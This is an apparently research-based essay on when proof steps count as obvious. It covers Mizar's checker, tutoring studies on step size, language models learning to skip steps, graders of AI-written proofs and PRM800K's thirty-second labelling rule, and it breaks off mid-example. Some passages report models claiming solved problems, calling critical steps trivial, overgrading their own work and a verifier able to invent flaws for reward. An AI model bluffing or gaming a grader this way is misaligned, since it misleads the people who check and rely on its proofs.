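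Take the general premise that if x is an ancestor of y and y is an ancestor of z, then x is an ancestor of z. This inference passes:

- Ann is an ancestor of Ben, and Ben is an ancestor of Cal.
- So Ann is an ancestor of Cal.

One instance of the general premise is enough, with Ann, Ben and Cal for x, y and z. This one fails:

- Ann is an ancestor of Ben, Ben is an ancestor of Cal, and Cal is an ancestor of Dee.
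- So Ann is an ancestor of Dee.

We need the general premise twice to show that Ann is an ancestor of Dee, for example once to get from Ann to Cal and once to get from Cal to Dee. No single instance is enough, because if Ben is the middle person, we also need to know that Ben is an ancestor of Dee, and if Cal is, we also need to know that Ann is an ancestor of Cal.

Piotr Rudnicki developed the idea in 1987 for proof checkers and for teaching logic, in a form that leads directly to an algorithm. He worked on Mizar, a proof language that Andrzej Trybulec designed in 1973 to resemble ordinary mathematical writing. In Mizar, a writer states a line and then lists, after the word "by", the earlier lines or theorems it follows from. The writer doesn't name a rule of inference, because a built-in checker decides whether the line follows obviously enough. Carneiro (2023), in *Reimplementing Mizar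 in Rust*, counted 1,434 articles and over 65,000 theorems in Mizar's library.

Harrison explains in *A Mizar Mode for HOL* that a Mizar user can get around the limit by listing a premise more than once. The inference about Dee would pass if the writer cited the ancestor premise twice. Harrison admits this looks like a hack, but compares it to a mathematician's remark that a result follows by "using transitivity twice", which helps a reader.

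The definition doesn't match what people find obvious. It rejects the second ancestor inference, though hardly anyone who accepts the first would hesitate over the second. It also counts Peirce's Law as obvious, though most people need an argument for it. Peirce's Law contains no general claims, so there are no instances to count, and the definition doesn't limit how much truth-table reasoning an inference may involve.

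Mizar's users have run into the same problem. In *Explaining Mizar atomic inferences* (2008), Urban described a subtle inference that he understood only after using an automated theorem prover to explain it. He then set up a web page where people could click on any "by" to have the prover show which references it needed.

A better defence of the definition is that it gives a checker a sensible place to stop searching. No program can decide, for every inference in first-order logic, whether it is valid, so a checker without limits might search forever. *Mizar* (Paulson, 2026) describes the Mizar system's obvious inferences as a way to offer some automation while guaranteeing that the checker finishes.

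### Making the checker stronger

The checker is supposed to keep proofs readable as well as finish quickly. According to TPTP's *Mizar Proof Structure*, the inferences it accepts should be neither too strong nor too simple for a human reader, and a writer has to break larger ones into smaller steps. A checker that is too weak forces writers to spell out inferences that every reader would make anyway, while one that is too strong lets them write lines that readers can't follow.

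The current checker doesn't follow Davis's definition exactly. Carneiro explains that it assumes the conclusion is false, lists the ways that could be so, and tries to refute each one. It substitutes equal terms for one another and does arithmetic, which is enough to prove that 2 + 2 = 4 or that (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1. It then tries the general premises one at a time, then in pairs, and gives up if neither works.

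The writer has to switch on some of these abilities. The checker can do arithmetic with numerals only in a file that enables it, so the same line can pass in one file and fail in another. Similarly, a teacher might let pupils use a formula only after a certain lesson.

Trybulec and his colleagues could also replace the checker without changing the language. In *Computer aided reasoning*, Trybulec and Blair (1985) wanted to show how the choice of checker affects the way people use the language, so they wrote two proofs of one proposition, using the same idea, for two different checkers. The stronger checker used Davis's notion of obviousness.

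Harrison's work shows the effect most clearly. He built a Mizar-like language on top of another proof assistant and gave it a stronger prover. One of his examples is a puzzle by the logician Jerzy Łoś about two relations, P and Q. Both are transitive, like "ancestor of", and Q is also symmetric, so if it holds from x to y, it holds from y to x. For any x and y, at least one of the relations holds from x to y. The puzzle is to prove that P holds between all pairs or Q does. Harrison's proof takes 27 lines, but his prover can slowly find the whole proof itself if the user just states the result.

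Both versions are correct, but only the longer one shows a person why the result holds. Harrison presents it because he finds it more illuminating. He says that, if anything, people could criticise his prover for being too powerful. He also expects some readers to find the "obvious" steps unobvious, and suggests storing the machine's proofs so that each reader can choose a level of detail. Letting readers choose seems a better goal than finding one perfect setting for the checker, since readers differ so much, but it works only when a program has a proof to store.

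### Proof steps that tutors thought too large

A teacher has to judge how large a step is for a particular student. EPGY, a tutoring system for mathematical proofs, tried to judge this by giving an automated prover five seconds to confirm each line a student wrote. Schiller, Dietrich and Benzmüller (2008), in *Proof step analysis for proof tutoring*, report that the prover sometimes confirmed large steps within the limit and failed on steps that looked easy, so its speed was a poor guide to what a person would find large.

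Schiller and colleagues used human judgements instead. Thirty-seven students at Saarland University each spent about two hours working with what seemed to be a computer tutor to prove facts about relations. Four experts with teaching experience actually wrote the replies. They also labelled each student contribution for correctness, relevance and granularity. The granularity labels were "too detailed", "appropriate" and "too coarse-grained".

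One exercise was to prove that (R ∘ S)⁻¹ = S⁻¹ ∘ R⁻¹. Here R⁻¹ is R with each pair reversed, and (x, y) is in R ∘ S if there is a z with (x, z) in R and (z, y) in S. A student assumed that (x, y) is in (R ∘ S)⁻¹ and wrote on the next line that (x, y) is in S⁻¹ ∘ R⁻¹. The tutor labelled this correct but too coarse-grained, and asked for intermediate steps.

To measure such a step, the researchers had a program called Ωmega reconstruct what the student had left out:

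1. (y, x) is in R ∘ S. (Definition of the inverse.)
2. For some z, (y, z) is in R and (z, x) is in S. (Definition of composition.)
3. (z, y) is in R⁻¹. (Definition of the inverse.)
4. (x, z) is in S⁻¹. (Definition of the inverse.)
5. So (x, y) is in S⁻¹ ∘ R⁻¹. (Definition of composition.)

Each line applies one definition, theorem or lemma, which Schiller and colleagues call reasoning at the assertion level. Most logical systems use smaller steps. The inference from "U is a subset of V" and "a is in U" to "a is in V" takes one step at the assertion level but six rule applications in natural deduction, a standard system with separate rules for words like "and" and "all". The team had earlier counted inferences in natural deduction and in a system based on psychological research, but neither count matched the tutors' judgements well enough.

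The program then recorded several features of each reconstruction:

- how many inferences it contained
- how many different concepts it used
- how many of those concepts the student had used before, and how many were new
- how many the student had left unexplained
- how many new assumptions and subgoals it introduced

The step above has five inferences and two concepts that could be new to the student and that the student didn't mention. The researchers counted concepts separately because tutors never objected when a student applied the same definition twice in one step. They also had the system count applying a theorem as a single inference once the student had proved it.

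Learning programs were trained to predict the tutors' labels from these features. The data covered only 47 steps, all correct. The tutors had called 11 too coarse-grained, one too detailed and the rest appropriate, so calling every step appropriate would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. A decision tree was wrong on 13% of the steps held out from its training, and a support vector machine, a more flexible kind of classifier, on 6.4%. Their scores on kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, were 0.65 and 0.84.

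The decision trees were simple enough to read, and two rules emerged with about the same error rate:

- A step is too coarse-grained if it uses more than one concept that is new to the student.
- A step is too coarse-grained if it contains more than three inferences.

Under the first rule, size depends on the student's history, while under the second it doesn't depend on the student at all. The experiment included too few steps to show which rule better describes the tutors, so it gives only weak support to the idea that they were adjusting to each student. The sample also came from one area of mathematics, and only from dialogues in which a tutor had objected to the size of a correct step. Still, the experiment suggests that counting inferences can work if the unit is a whole definition or theorem. Dogramaci's objections to counting lines were about much smaller units.

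The labels may also reflect whether the student seems to understand a step, as well as its size. In another dialogue, a tutor called a student's last step correct but too coarse-grained and asked for a simple justification. The student answered that it followed from the definition of composition, and the tutor was satisfied. The inference was no smaller, but the tutor now had evidence that the student knew why it held. A student who wrongly believed that the order of R and S never matters could have written the same line.

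### Language models that learn to leave steps out

People often skip steps once they have practised a task. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models to do the same. In one example, the task is to solve A·B·x·C − D/F = 0 for x. A full solution takes four steps, moving D/F to the right and then dividing by C, A and B on separate lines. A shorter one moves D/F to the right and then divides by all three at once to get x = D/F/C/A/B.

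They used three tasks:

- solving equations like this one, with unfamiliar symbols in place of the letters and operators, as in an earlier experiment on how people learn to skip steps
- adding numbers digit by digit
- working out which way someone is facing after a series of turns

The models were Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion. Both are tiny and outdated by 2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

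The researchers first trained each model on full solutions, along with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps". Then they asked the model for solutions one or two steps shorter, kept those that reached the right answer, added them to the full solutions and trained again. They repeated this five times. Finally, they trained a model on the mixture without telling it how many steps to use, to see whether it would still skip steps.

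At first, Llama 2 got the right answer 8% of the time when it had to leave out one step of an equation, and 3% of the time when it had to leave out two. By the end, more than 90% of its shortened solutions were correct. On the other two tasks, the models didn't shorten their solutions at all until the researchers gave them some examples with steps missing.

After this training, the models still solved over 99% of problems of the kind they had trained on, usually in fewer steps. Llama 2's average for addition fell from 2.9 steps to 1.5. The researchers also tested the models on longer problems. For addition, the models trained on numbers of up to three digits, and the hardest test used two numbers of four to seven digits. The table gives the percentage of right answers after training on full solutions only, and then after five rounds with shortened ones.

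| Task | Model | Longer problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Llama 2 | 86 → 91 | 8 → 8 |
| Equations | phi-3-mini | 98 → 99 | 4 → 11 |
| Addition | Llama 2 | 0 → 14 | 0 → 5 |
| Addition | phi-3-mini | 36 → 47 | 5 → 15 |
| Turns | Llama 2 | 90 → 89 | 42 → 52 |
| Turns | phi-3-mini | 91 → 94 | 63 → 74 |

Most scores rose, and more training on full solutions didn't produce the same gains. But larger inferences can't explain all of the improvement. On the hardest problems about turns, Llama 2 improved by ten percentage points while writing as many steps as before, about 19 on average. Perhaps the more varied solutions made it better at single steps, or at choosing which steps it could safely leave out.

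The models trained only on full solutions also skipped steps on long problems without being taught to, and this often led to wrong answers. So a reader can't tell just from a solution being short whether the model is practised or has lost track of the problem.

### Basic inference, shortcut or leap

Suppose a model has learned to go from A·B·x·C = D/F straight to x = D/F/C/A/B, and is always right. There are at least three explanations:

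- The model works out the intermediate results internally and doesn't write them down. The text then has a gap, but the model hasn't made a larger inference.
- It has learned a general rule for dividing by several things at once, and applies it directly. If it relies on no other rule, the inference is basic for the model.
- It has learned a shortcut that happens to work on these problems, such as copying the right-hand side and then dividing by every other letter. This would go wrong on A·x + B = C, where it gives C/A/B instead of (C − B)/A.

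Liu, Guo and colleagues take the results on longer problems as evidence that the models hadn't just learned biased shortcuts. The results are some evidence of this, because a method that depended on the length of the training problems should fail on longer ones. But a shortcut that depended on the kind of problem could still work, since the longer problems were of the same kind. Changing the structure of the problems would be more informative, for instance by adding a type of equation for which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

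Researchers would have to look inside the model to tell whether it computes hidden intermediate results or applies a single larger rule, because either would produce right answers. If they found an internal value that corresponded to A·B·x = D/F/C, and altering it changed the final answer in the expected way, that would suggest the model was still using the intermediate result.

Even if the inference is basic for the model, it could still be a leap. On Schechter's view, that depends on whether the model needs the rule, not on whether it has mastered it. A model that can solve the equation in four steps doesn't seem to need the two-step version, unless its output must be very short. Justification also depends on which of the three explanations is correct. A model that has learned a general rule for division is better justified than one that has learned to copy letters, even if their answers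 match on every problem they are given.

### Relative to a reasoner or relative to a checker

An inference is obvious to a reasoner if that reasoner, with their present knowledge and practice, can find it, check it or feel certain of it without help. A tutor may misjudge this by thinking a student is ready for a step she can't follow, and the student may misjudge it by thinking she follows the step when she doesn't. Whether an inference is obvious to a student can also change within a single lesson.

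An inference is obvious relative to a checker if the program accepts it. Carneiro found no full specification of Mizar to compare the program with, because a Mizar proof is just a text that the verifier accepts. Anyone can find out whether an inference is obvious relative to Mizar by running the program. The result doesn't show whether a person could follow the inference, and it doesn't quite guarantee that the inference preserves truth. Carneiro found four errors in the original program that could have let it accept a false result, although nothing in the library relied on them.

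Checkers also have something like basic inferences. When a Mizar file switches on arithmetic, the checker treats "+" as addition without proof, and the language has no way to supply one. Carneiro points out that if someone changed the definition of "+" to mean subtraction, the checker would still accept 2 + 2 = 4, and a user could then prove a contradiction. He proposes adding justifications for these built-in facts. A programmer could also build in Fermat's Last Theorem, and anyone who used it would be relying on the programmer's reasons for including it.

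A process reward model is also a program, but it is closer to the classifier that Schiller and colleagues trained than to Mizar's checker. Its scores are supposed to match labellers' judgements, so it can be wrong about what they would accept. The labellers are usually different reasoners from the model that wrote the solution, so training the model to skip steps can make larger inferences easy for it without making them easier for a labeller to check. The labeller could ask for the longer version, as a tutor would, but a model that can write out the skipped steps may not have used them to reach its answer.

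## Which omitted steps count as errors in a proof

Labellers of AI-written proofs often find a line that is true but not fully explained, and have to decide whether the omission is harmless or a mistake. The logician Gottlob Frege had the strictest standard, which was that a proof should leave nothing out.

### Frege's gap-free proofs

Frege hoped to show that arithmetic follows from logic alone. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) he complained that mathematicians are content when each transition in a proof seems evident, and don't ask what makes it evident. One such transition may combine several simpler inferences, and one of these may depend on an unstated assumption that comes from intuition rather than logic. A proof that relied on a picture of the number line in this way wouldn't show that arithmetic follows from logic alone.

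His remedy was a formal language with a few axioms and very few rules of inference, in which every line must follow from earlier ones by a stated rule. He knew that even slightly complicated proofs would become extremely long.

In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege, pointing out that Frege's system led to a contradiction. The fault lay in Basic Law V, the one axiom Frege had already said people might dispute. So a proof without gaps can still start from a false premise. But because Frege had written down everything he assumed, he could tell which assumption to suspect.

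### What published proofs leave out

Hardly any mathematician writes as Frege wanted. Here is a common proof that √2 is irrational:

1. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then p² = 2q², so p is even.
3. So q is even too, which contradicts line 1.

Line 2 leaves out the fact that the square of an odd number is odd, and line 3 leaves out the calculation in which p = 2k gives 4k² = 2q², and so q² = 2k². Few readers would object to either omission.

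Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, distinguished three kinds of gap:

- An inferential gap exists when the argument the mathematician has in mind isn't actually a proof.
- An enthymematic gap exists when the mathematician has the whole argument in mind but doesn't write all of it down.
- An untraversed gap exists when the mathematician hasn't checked every inference in the argument, perhaps because a calculation looks routine.

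The gaps in the proof about √2 are usually enthymematic, but a reader can't tell this from the text, as with the one-line solution to 3(x + 2) = 21. Fallis argued that mathematicians sometimes leave untraversed gaps on purpose and that other mathematicians accept this. If so, publication doesn't show that anyone has gone through every inference. Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee and concluded, in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, that their refereeing practices limit the number of certain intentional gaps in published proofs.

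Nearly every step in every published proof leaves out lines of the corresponding formal derivation, so defining a gap as any such omission can't separate harmless omissions from harmful ones. Some philosophers instead define gaps relative to a mathematical practice, meaning roughly the language, results and ways of reasoning that a community accepts at a given time.

On a more practical view, a gap is acceptable if the intended reader could fill it. This explains why a research article can omit steps that a textbook must include. Kenny Easwaran similarly calls a proof transferable if a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem using only the proof and what they already know.

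The view needs some limit on effort, though. Given enough years, a brilliant enough reader could fill the gap between the axioms of arithmetic and Fermat's Last Theorem. One could borrow a limit from Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell, who call a proof fixable if other experts can correct its mistakes without devising significant new mathematics. Similarly, a reader might have to work to fill an acceptable gap, but wouldn't have to invent anything. This limit seems about right, but "significant" is hardly more precise than "obvious".

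Many philosophers and mathematicians still see formal derivations as the source of an ordinary proof's rigour. On this "Standard View", an informal proof is good if it corresponds to a formal derivation that somebody could in principle write out. It is then puzzling how anyone can be confident that such a long derivation contains no mistake. If each inference had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong, a derivation with 10,000 inferences would be flawless with probability

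$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37.$$

The reliability of ordinary proofs must come from something other than care over each inference. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* discusses Jeremy Avigad's 2020 defence of the Standard View. Avigad describes the strategies mathematicians use to write rigorous proofs despite the length of the derivations. For example, they can divide a proof into lemmas that people check separately and reuse elsewhere. A proof that omits routine detail can also be easier to check than a complete one, because the reader can see how the parts fit together.

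### How far mathematicians agree

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether to accept it, which suggests that they don't share a clear sense of which gaps matter. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, which makes sense because one flaw is enough to reject a proof, but accepting it requires trusting that it has none.

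Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians largely agreed about the typical proofs but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. They regarded these two as unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently. Labellers will probably agree about most ordinary proofs, but not all.

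### When a language model calls a step trivial

When an expert writes "clearly" in a journal article, readers often assume that the expert could explain why. This assumption is much harder to make about language models.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts graded every solution out of seven points. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, but the best averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and most averaged 2 or less. The most common kind of failure was flawed logic, which included unjustified leaps. Models also tended to treat critical steps of a proof as trivial, and o3-mini did this often.

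These scores are now only of historical interest, but the grading problem remains. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 competition problems, and had 13 judges mark them as correct or incorrect. The judges could accept a proof that skipped something requiring little reasoning or manual work. They had to reject one that:

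- called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious why
- left out long algebraic calculations, even if it outlined the method
- generalised from a pattern without proving it
- relied on an obscure or non-existent theorem

The judges were to assume that a model couldn't derive any step it called "trivial". The models had been instructed to explain every step and to say so if they couldn't prove something. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included such an admission, and o3 wrote 109 of those. Because these admissions were so rare, the word "trivial" is weak evidence that a model could supply the missing argument.

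The judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded. If *p* is the chance that a judge makes a mistake, and judges make mistakes independently, then

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904,$$

which gives a *p* of about 5%. The calculation assumes that every proof has a correct label and that judges disagree only when one of them misses it. That is reasonable here, because most disagreements came from errors that a judge had overlooked, not from different standards. The judges had also refined their guidelines during a pilot phase, unlike the mathematicians in the calculus study.

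Too much detail can also be a problem. INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, the guide for these judges, allowed them to decline to grade a solution with dozens of lines of convoluted calculation, so they might well have declined to grade a proof that met Frege's standard.

### Three different grading rules

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has labels for single steps instead of whole proofs. In over 500 hours of work, 52 annotators labelled the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by three models to recent olympiad-level problems. They judged 58% of the steps correct.

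When a solution said that one case followed by an argument like an earlier one, the annotators had to check whether it did. If so, the step was correct, even though the solution didn't spell out the argument. Suppose a model has just proved that √2 is irrational and adds, "The same argument works for √3." This is correct, because if 3 divides p² then it divides p. If the model instead writes, "The same argument works for √4," the step is wrong, since √4 is 2. The argument fails because 4 can divide p² without dividing p, for example when p is 2. Both sentences leave out the same amount of reasoning, but an annotator who fills in the missing lines will accept the first and reject the second.

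Under this rule, the annotator does work that Dekoninck and colleagues expected the model to do. The rule tests whether a gap can be filled but gives little evidence about whether the model could have filled it, so a lucky guess about √3 would pass.

A missing case is also hard to label, because there is no step on the page to mark as wrong. If a proof omitted a case, the annotators marked its conclusion as incorrect. If the omission affected an intermediate result, they marked the step that stated the result and every later step that depended on it. So they could label many steps incorrect because of one omission, including steps whose inferences were sound.

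*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) scores whole proofs on a three-level scale. A complete proof scores 1, a generally correct proof with omitted details or minor errors scores 0.5, and a proof with fatal errors or severe omissions scores 0. The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | Omitted reasoning | Small mistake | Result cited without proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Accepted if it takes little work to fill in | Accepted if easy to fix | Accepted if well known |
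| Pandit and colleagues | Accepted if the annotator confirms that it works | Rejected | Accepted if it applies and the solution uses it correctly |
| Shao and colleagues | Half marks, or none if severe | Half marks | Loses marks if it comes from a paper |

So the same proof could pass under one set of rules and lose marks under another. None of the three is right for every purpose. A teacher checking whether a pupil understands a proof has good reason to penalise gaps that a mathematician checking a theorem would be willing to fill in.

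### Automated graders and missing arguments

When a program grades proofs during training, how it treats gaps affects how the model learns to write. Early graders were far too generous. Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade solutions using a correct solution and a marking scheme they had written. It gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human experts gave them 0.9. It often awarded points for unjustified reasoning.

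Stronger models judge proofs more accurately. On a test set from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, about as often as the human judges agreed with each other. The differences between models were larger when they labelled single steps of harder proofs. Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, accepted 90% of the correct steps but caught only 22% of the incorrect ones.

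In one example, a model split a proof about a number α into cases. It covered the case where the whole-number part of α was odd and the rest was at least 2/3, but omitted the case where the whole-number part was even and the rest was below 1/3. Human annotators rejected the step as incomplete, but the verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted it.

Weak mathematical ability probably explains many such mistakes, but the instructions may have contributed. The human annotators had explicit rules about logical leaps and missing cases. The verifiers' prompt required them to check only whether a step's content was correct and "logically consistent" with what came before, which is a weaker requirement than following from it. "This number is odd" is consistent with "this number is prime", but doesn't follow from it, because the number could be 2. A verifier could obey its prompt and still accept a leap.

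Shao and colleagues trained a verifier to find gaps and errors. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores were to theirs. The verifier could still earn this reward if it gave a flawed proof the right score but invented the flaw, so they trained it with feedback from a second model that checked whether the reported problems were real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by that second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

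They then used the verifier to train a model that wrote proofs and graded its own work. If the output has the right format, the reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the model gives itself and *m* is the quality of its self-assessment. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A proof with missing details has an *s* of 0.5. If the model admits this accurately, it earns 0.62, but if it claims a perfect score, it earns at most 0.50. So the model has a reason to fill its gaps, and a smaller reason to admit the ones it can't fill.

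Expert graders judged that the resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. To train the verifier further, Shao and colleagues eventually replaced human labels with automatic ones, which gave a proof full marks if repeated checks found no genuine problem. They report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if the verifier consistently overlooks one kind of omission, more checks won't reveal it.

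### Finding and filling missing steps

Gaps also matter when models learn from written solutions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls a place where a solution omits necessary intermediate steps a "thought leap", although in the terms used here it is a gap. Formally, there is a thought leap between steps *k* and *k* + 1 if

$$V(s_k,s_{k+1})=\text{False},$$

where *V* indicates whether the transition is detailed enough and logically sound. The definition doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

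The researchers created gaps by deleting steps from solutions that had at least six. They usually removed between one and three, and always kept the last step. They left about a fifth of the solutions intact so that a model could learn to recognize when nothing was missing. They then trained CoT-Bridge, a model with 7 billion parameters, to find the gaps and write the missing steps. On test solutions, it found 78% of all the gaps, and 78% of the gaps it reported were in the right place. A general model ten times larger, without special training, scored about 34% on both measures.

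These figures measure how well CoT-Bridge finds deleted text. They don't directly measure whether a reader needs that text to follow the solution. Deleting a redundant line leaves no real gap, but the test still counts the deletion as one. A gap already present in the original solution doesn't count, because the test treats the original as complete.

The effect of filling the gaps on learning is better evidence that the missing steps mattered. The researchers used CoT-Bridge to fill gaps in two collections of mathematical solutions, trained small models on the completed solutions and tested the models on six benchmarks. They also tried inserting steps at random places.

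| Model and training data | Original | Steps added at random | Gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | 33.1 | 33.1 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NuminaMath | 43.9 | not shown | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.6 | 44.4 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.9 | 53.5 | 56.3 |

The numbers are average percentages of correct answers. Filling the detected gaps helped more than adding steps at random, so longer solutions alone don't explain the improvement. But adding steps at random also helped the Qwen model, which suggests some of the benefit came from extra explanation wherever it appeared.

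In a separate experiment, the researchers deleted steps from training solutions. After 200 rounds of training on the original solutions, Llama solved 67.6% of a set of grade-school problems. When up to three steps were missing from each training solution, it solved only 39.8%. The second figure varied during training, from about 48% at one point to 27% at another, so the exact size of the drop isn't very informative.

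This result is compatible with the earlier experiments by Liu, Guo and colleagues, in which models improved after training on shortened solutions, because random deletion lacks the safeguards used there. Those models wrote the shorter solutions themselves, the researchers kept only ones with correct answers, and the full solutions stayed in the training data. Omitting steps may harm training only when the model has not yet learned to do them. Both sets of experiments used small models, so the right amount of detail may differ for larger ones.

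### What a computer-checked proof settles

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle come close to Frege's ideal. A user can have the program find routine arguments, but a small trusted part of the program still checks the result against fixed rules, so nobody has to decide whether an omitted inference was obvious. If this checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, unless the checker has a bug.

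In 2025, models were much worse at writing formal proofs than ordinary ones. On problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, Dekoninck and colleagues reported that the best formal model they considered solved under 19%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote acceptable ordinary proofs for about 83% of the subset they graded. Seed-Prover, a more elaborate system for writing formal proofs, reached 50% the same year.

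Even a perfect checker can't decide whether the formal statement means what people intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that for every whole number n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Suppose someone puts the quantifiers in the wrong order and writes that no positive x, y and z satisfy the equation for every n greater than 2. The new statement looks similar, but it says only that no three numbers work for all these exponents at once. It has a very short proof:

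1. Suppose x³ + y³ = z³. Then z is greater than both x and y.
2. So z⁴ = z·x³ + z·y³ > x⁴ + y⁴.
3. So the same three numbers can't satisfy the equation for both n = 3 and n = 4.

A proof assistant would rightly accept a formal version of this argument, but it wouldn't have checked Fermat's Last Theorem. To notice the mistake, a person has to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, though not the proof. A program can help by comparing the statement with another formal version, but someone still has to judge whether that version has the same meaning as the original sentence.

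## The PRM800K rule that a step must be quick to check

Labellers mostly judge reasoning written in ordinary prose and algebra, which no proof assistant can check as it stands, so they need instructions on how much a step may leave out. PRM800K, a dataset of step labels that OpenAI released in 2023, has an unusually definite rule in its instructions that a labeller should be able to verify a step in about thirty seconds, without pencil and paper.

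### How OpenAI collected the labels

Lightman and colleagues took their problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems, and had a version of GPT-4 write the solutions. Labellers rated each step positive ("Great" in the instructions), neutral ("Okay") or negative ("Bad"). They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

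The full collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality checks and unfinished work, the researchers had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The labelling had two phases. In phase 1, which produced about 5% of the labels, the model generated several alternatives for each step and labellers rated them all. If every alternative was bad, a labeller could write a better one. This process was slow, and the alternatives were often repetitive. In phase 2, the model generated whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first bad step. The researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their latest reward model had scored highly, to find the mistakes it was missing. In phase 2, 13% of the solutions ended correctly, compared with 85% in phase 1, but 74% of the steps were still correct.

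Labelling each solution only up to its first bad step kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both methods give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Stopping there also limited the labellers' work, since anyone who judges a solution without relying on its final answer has to look for the first mistake anyway.

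Before starting phase 2, each labeller rated 30 screening questions and had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers also mixed 10 to 20 check problems into each of the ten rounds of phase 2 and removed labellers whose quality fell too far. The 75% pass mark allows a fair amount of disagreement. Some of it is probably due to carelessness, but the instructions also leave many labels to the labeller's judgement.

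The labels were clearly useful. In a talk that OpenAI published, lead author Hunter Lightman said that GPT-4 got 69.6% of the test problems right when the researchers took its most common answer, 72.4% when an outcome reward model chose the answer, and 78.2% when the reward model trained on PRM800K chose it. But the researchers didn't collect a second set of labels without the limit on checking time, so these results don't show that the limit helped.

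### Thirty seconds without pencil and paper

To earn a "Great", a step has to be correct, fit its context and be something a smart person might try. It also has to be quick to verify, and here the instructions go into detail:

- About thirty seconds should be enough, or somewhat longer if the labeller is rusty in an area such as trigonometry.
- The labeller may use a calculator for simple calculations.
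- The labeller may look up a theorem if a quick web search will find it.
- If the labeller needs pencil and paper, or the theorem is more obscure, the step is "Bad".

A correct step can therefore get the same label as an incorrect one. Under the instructions, a step that needs pencil and paper to check wasn't explained well enough. The tutors that Schiller and colleagues studied could call a step both correct and too coarse-grained, but PRM800K's labellers had to express both judgements in a single rating. The published records don't include a reason for each rating, so nobody can count how many negative steps were correct. Lightman and colleagues describe the reward model's score for a solution as the probability that every step is correct. Given what the labels mean, it is closer to the probability that a labeller would have accepted every step.

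In phase 2, a step that was too large also ended the labelling. Suppose the fourth line of a solution is true but takes a page of algebra to confirm, and the ninth line is false. A labeller who follows the rule stops at the fourth line and never labels the error in the ninth.

How much reasoning someone can check in thirty seconds depends on who they are. Lightman said in OpenAI's talk that the team ended up recruiting mathematics and physics PhD students, who can check in half a minute what might take a schoolchild an hour. In the discussion afterwards, the chief learning officer of Khan Academy, which makes tutoring software, liked the idea of process models because pupils work through steps too. But one can't tell from the PhD students' labels which steps a pupil could follow.

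Lightman also pointed out that harder mathematics needs labellers with more expertise. If a team hired olympiad medallists and kept the same instructions, the thirty-second rule would allow larger steps. The labelling prompt in *VersaPRM* (2025) gives a similar rule to a language model but leaves out the thirty-second limit.

Hard results like the Jacobian counterexample can be quick to check, so the time limit doesn't exclude every large step. One of the problems that Lightman and colleagues discuss is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. GPT-4 got it right about once in a thousand attempts, and a successful solution took about 25 lines of trigonometric identities to reach −√3. Yet anyone can check the result on a calculator in a few seconds:

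$$\tan 100^\circ + 4\sin 100^\circ \approx -5.6713 + 3.9392 = -1.7321 \approx -\sqrt{3}.$$

The time limit alone wouldn't stop a model from writing the answer on its first line. The instructions address this separately by requiring a final answer to follow clearly from the earlier reasoning. They don't require this as explicitly for intermediate results, so a labeller with a calculator might accept the same equation halfway through a longer solution.

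A small, simple step can also hide a mistake. In another example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model's solution correctly gives 5 × 6 = 30 possibilities. It then gives the number of ways to exchange balls of the same colour as five, on the grounds that there are five colours.

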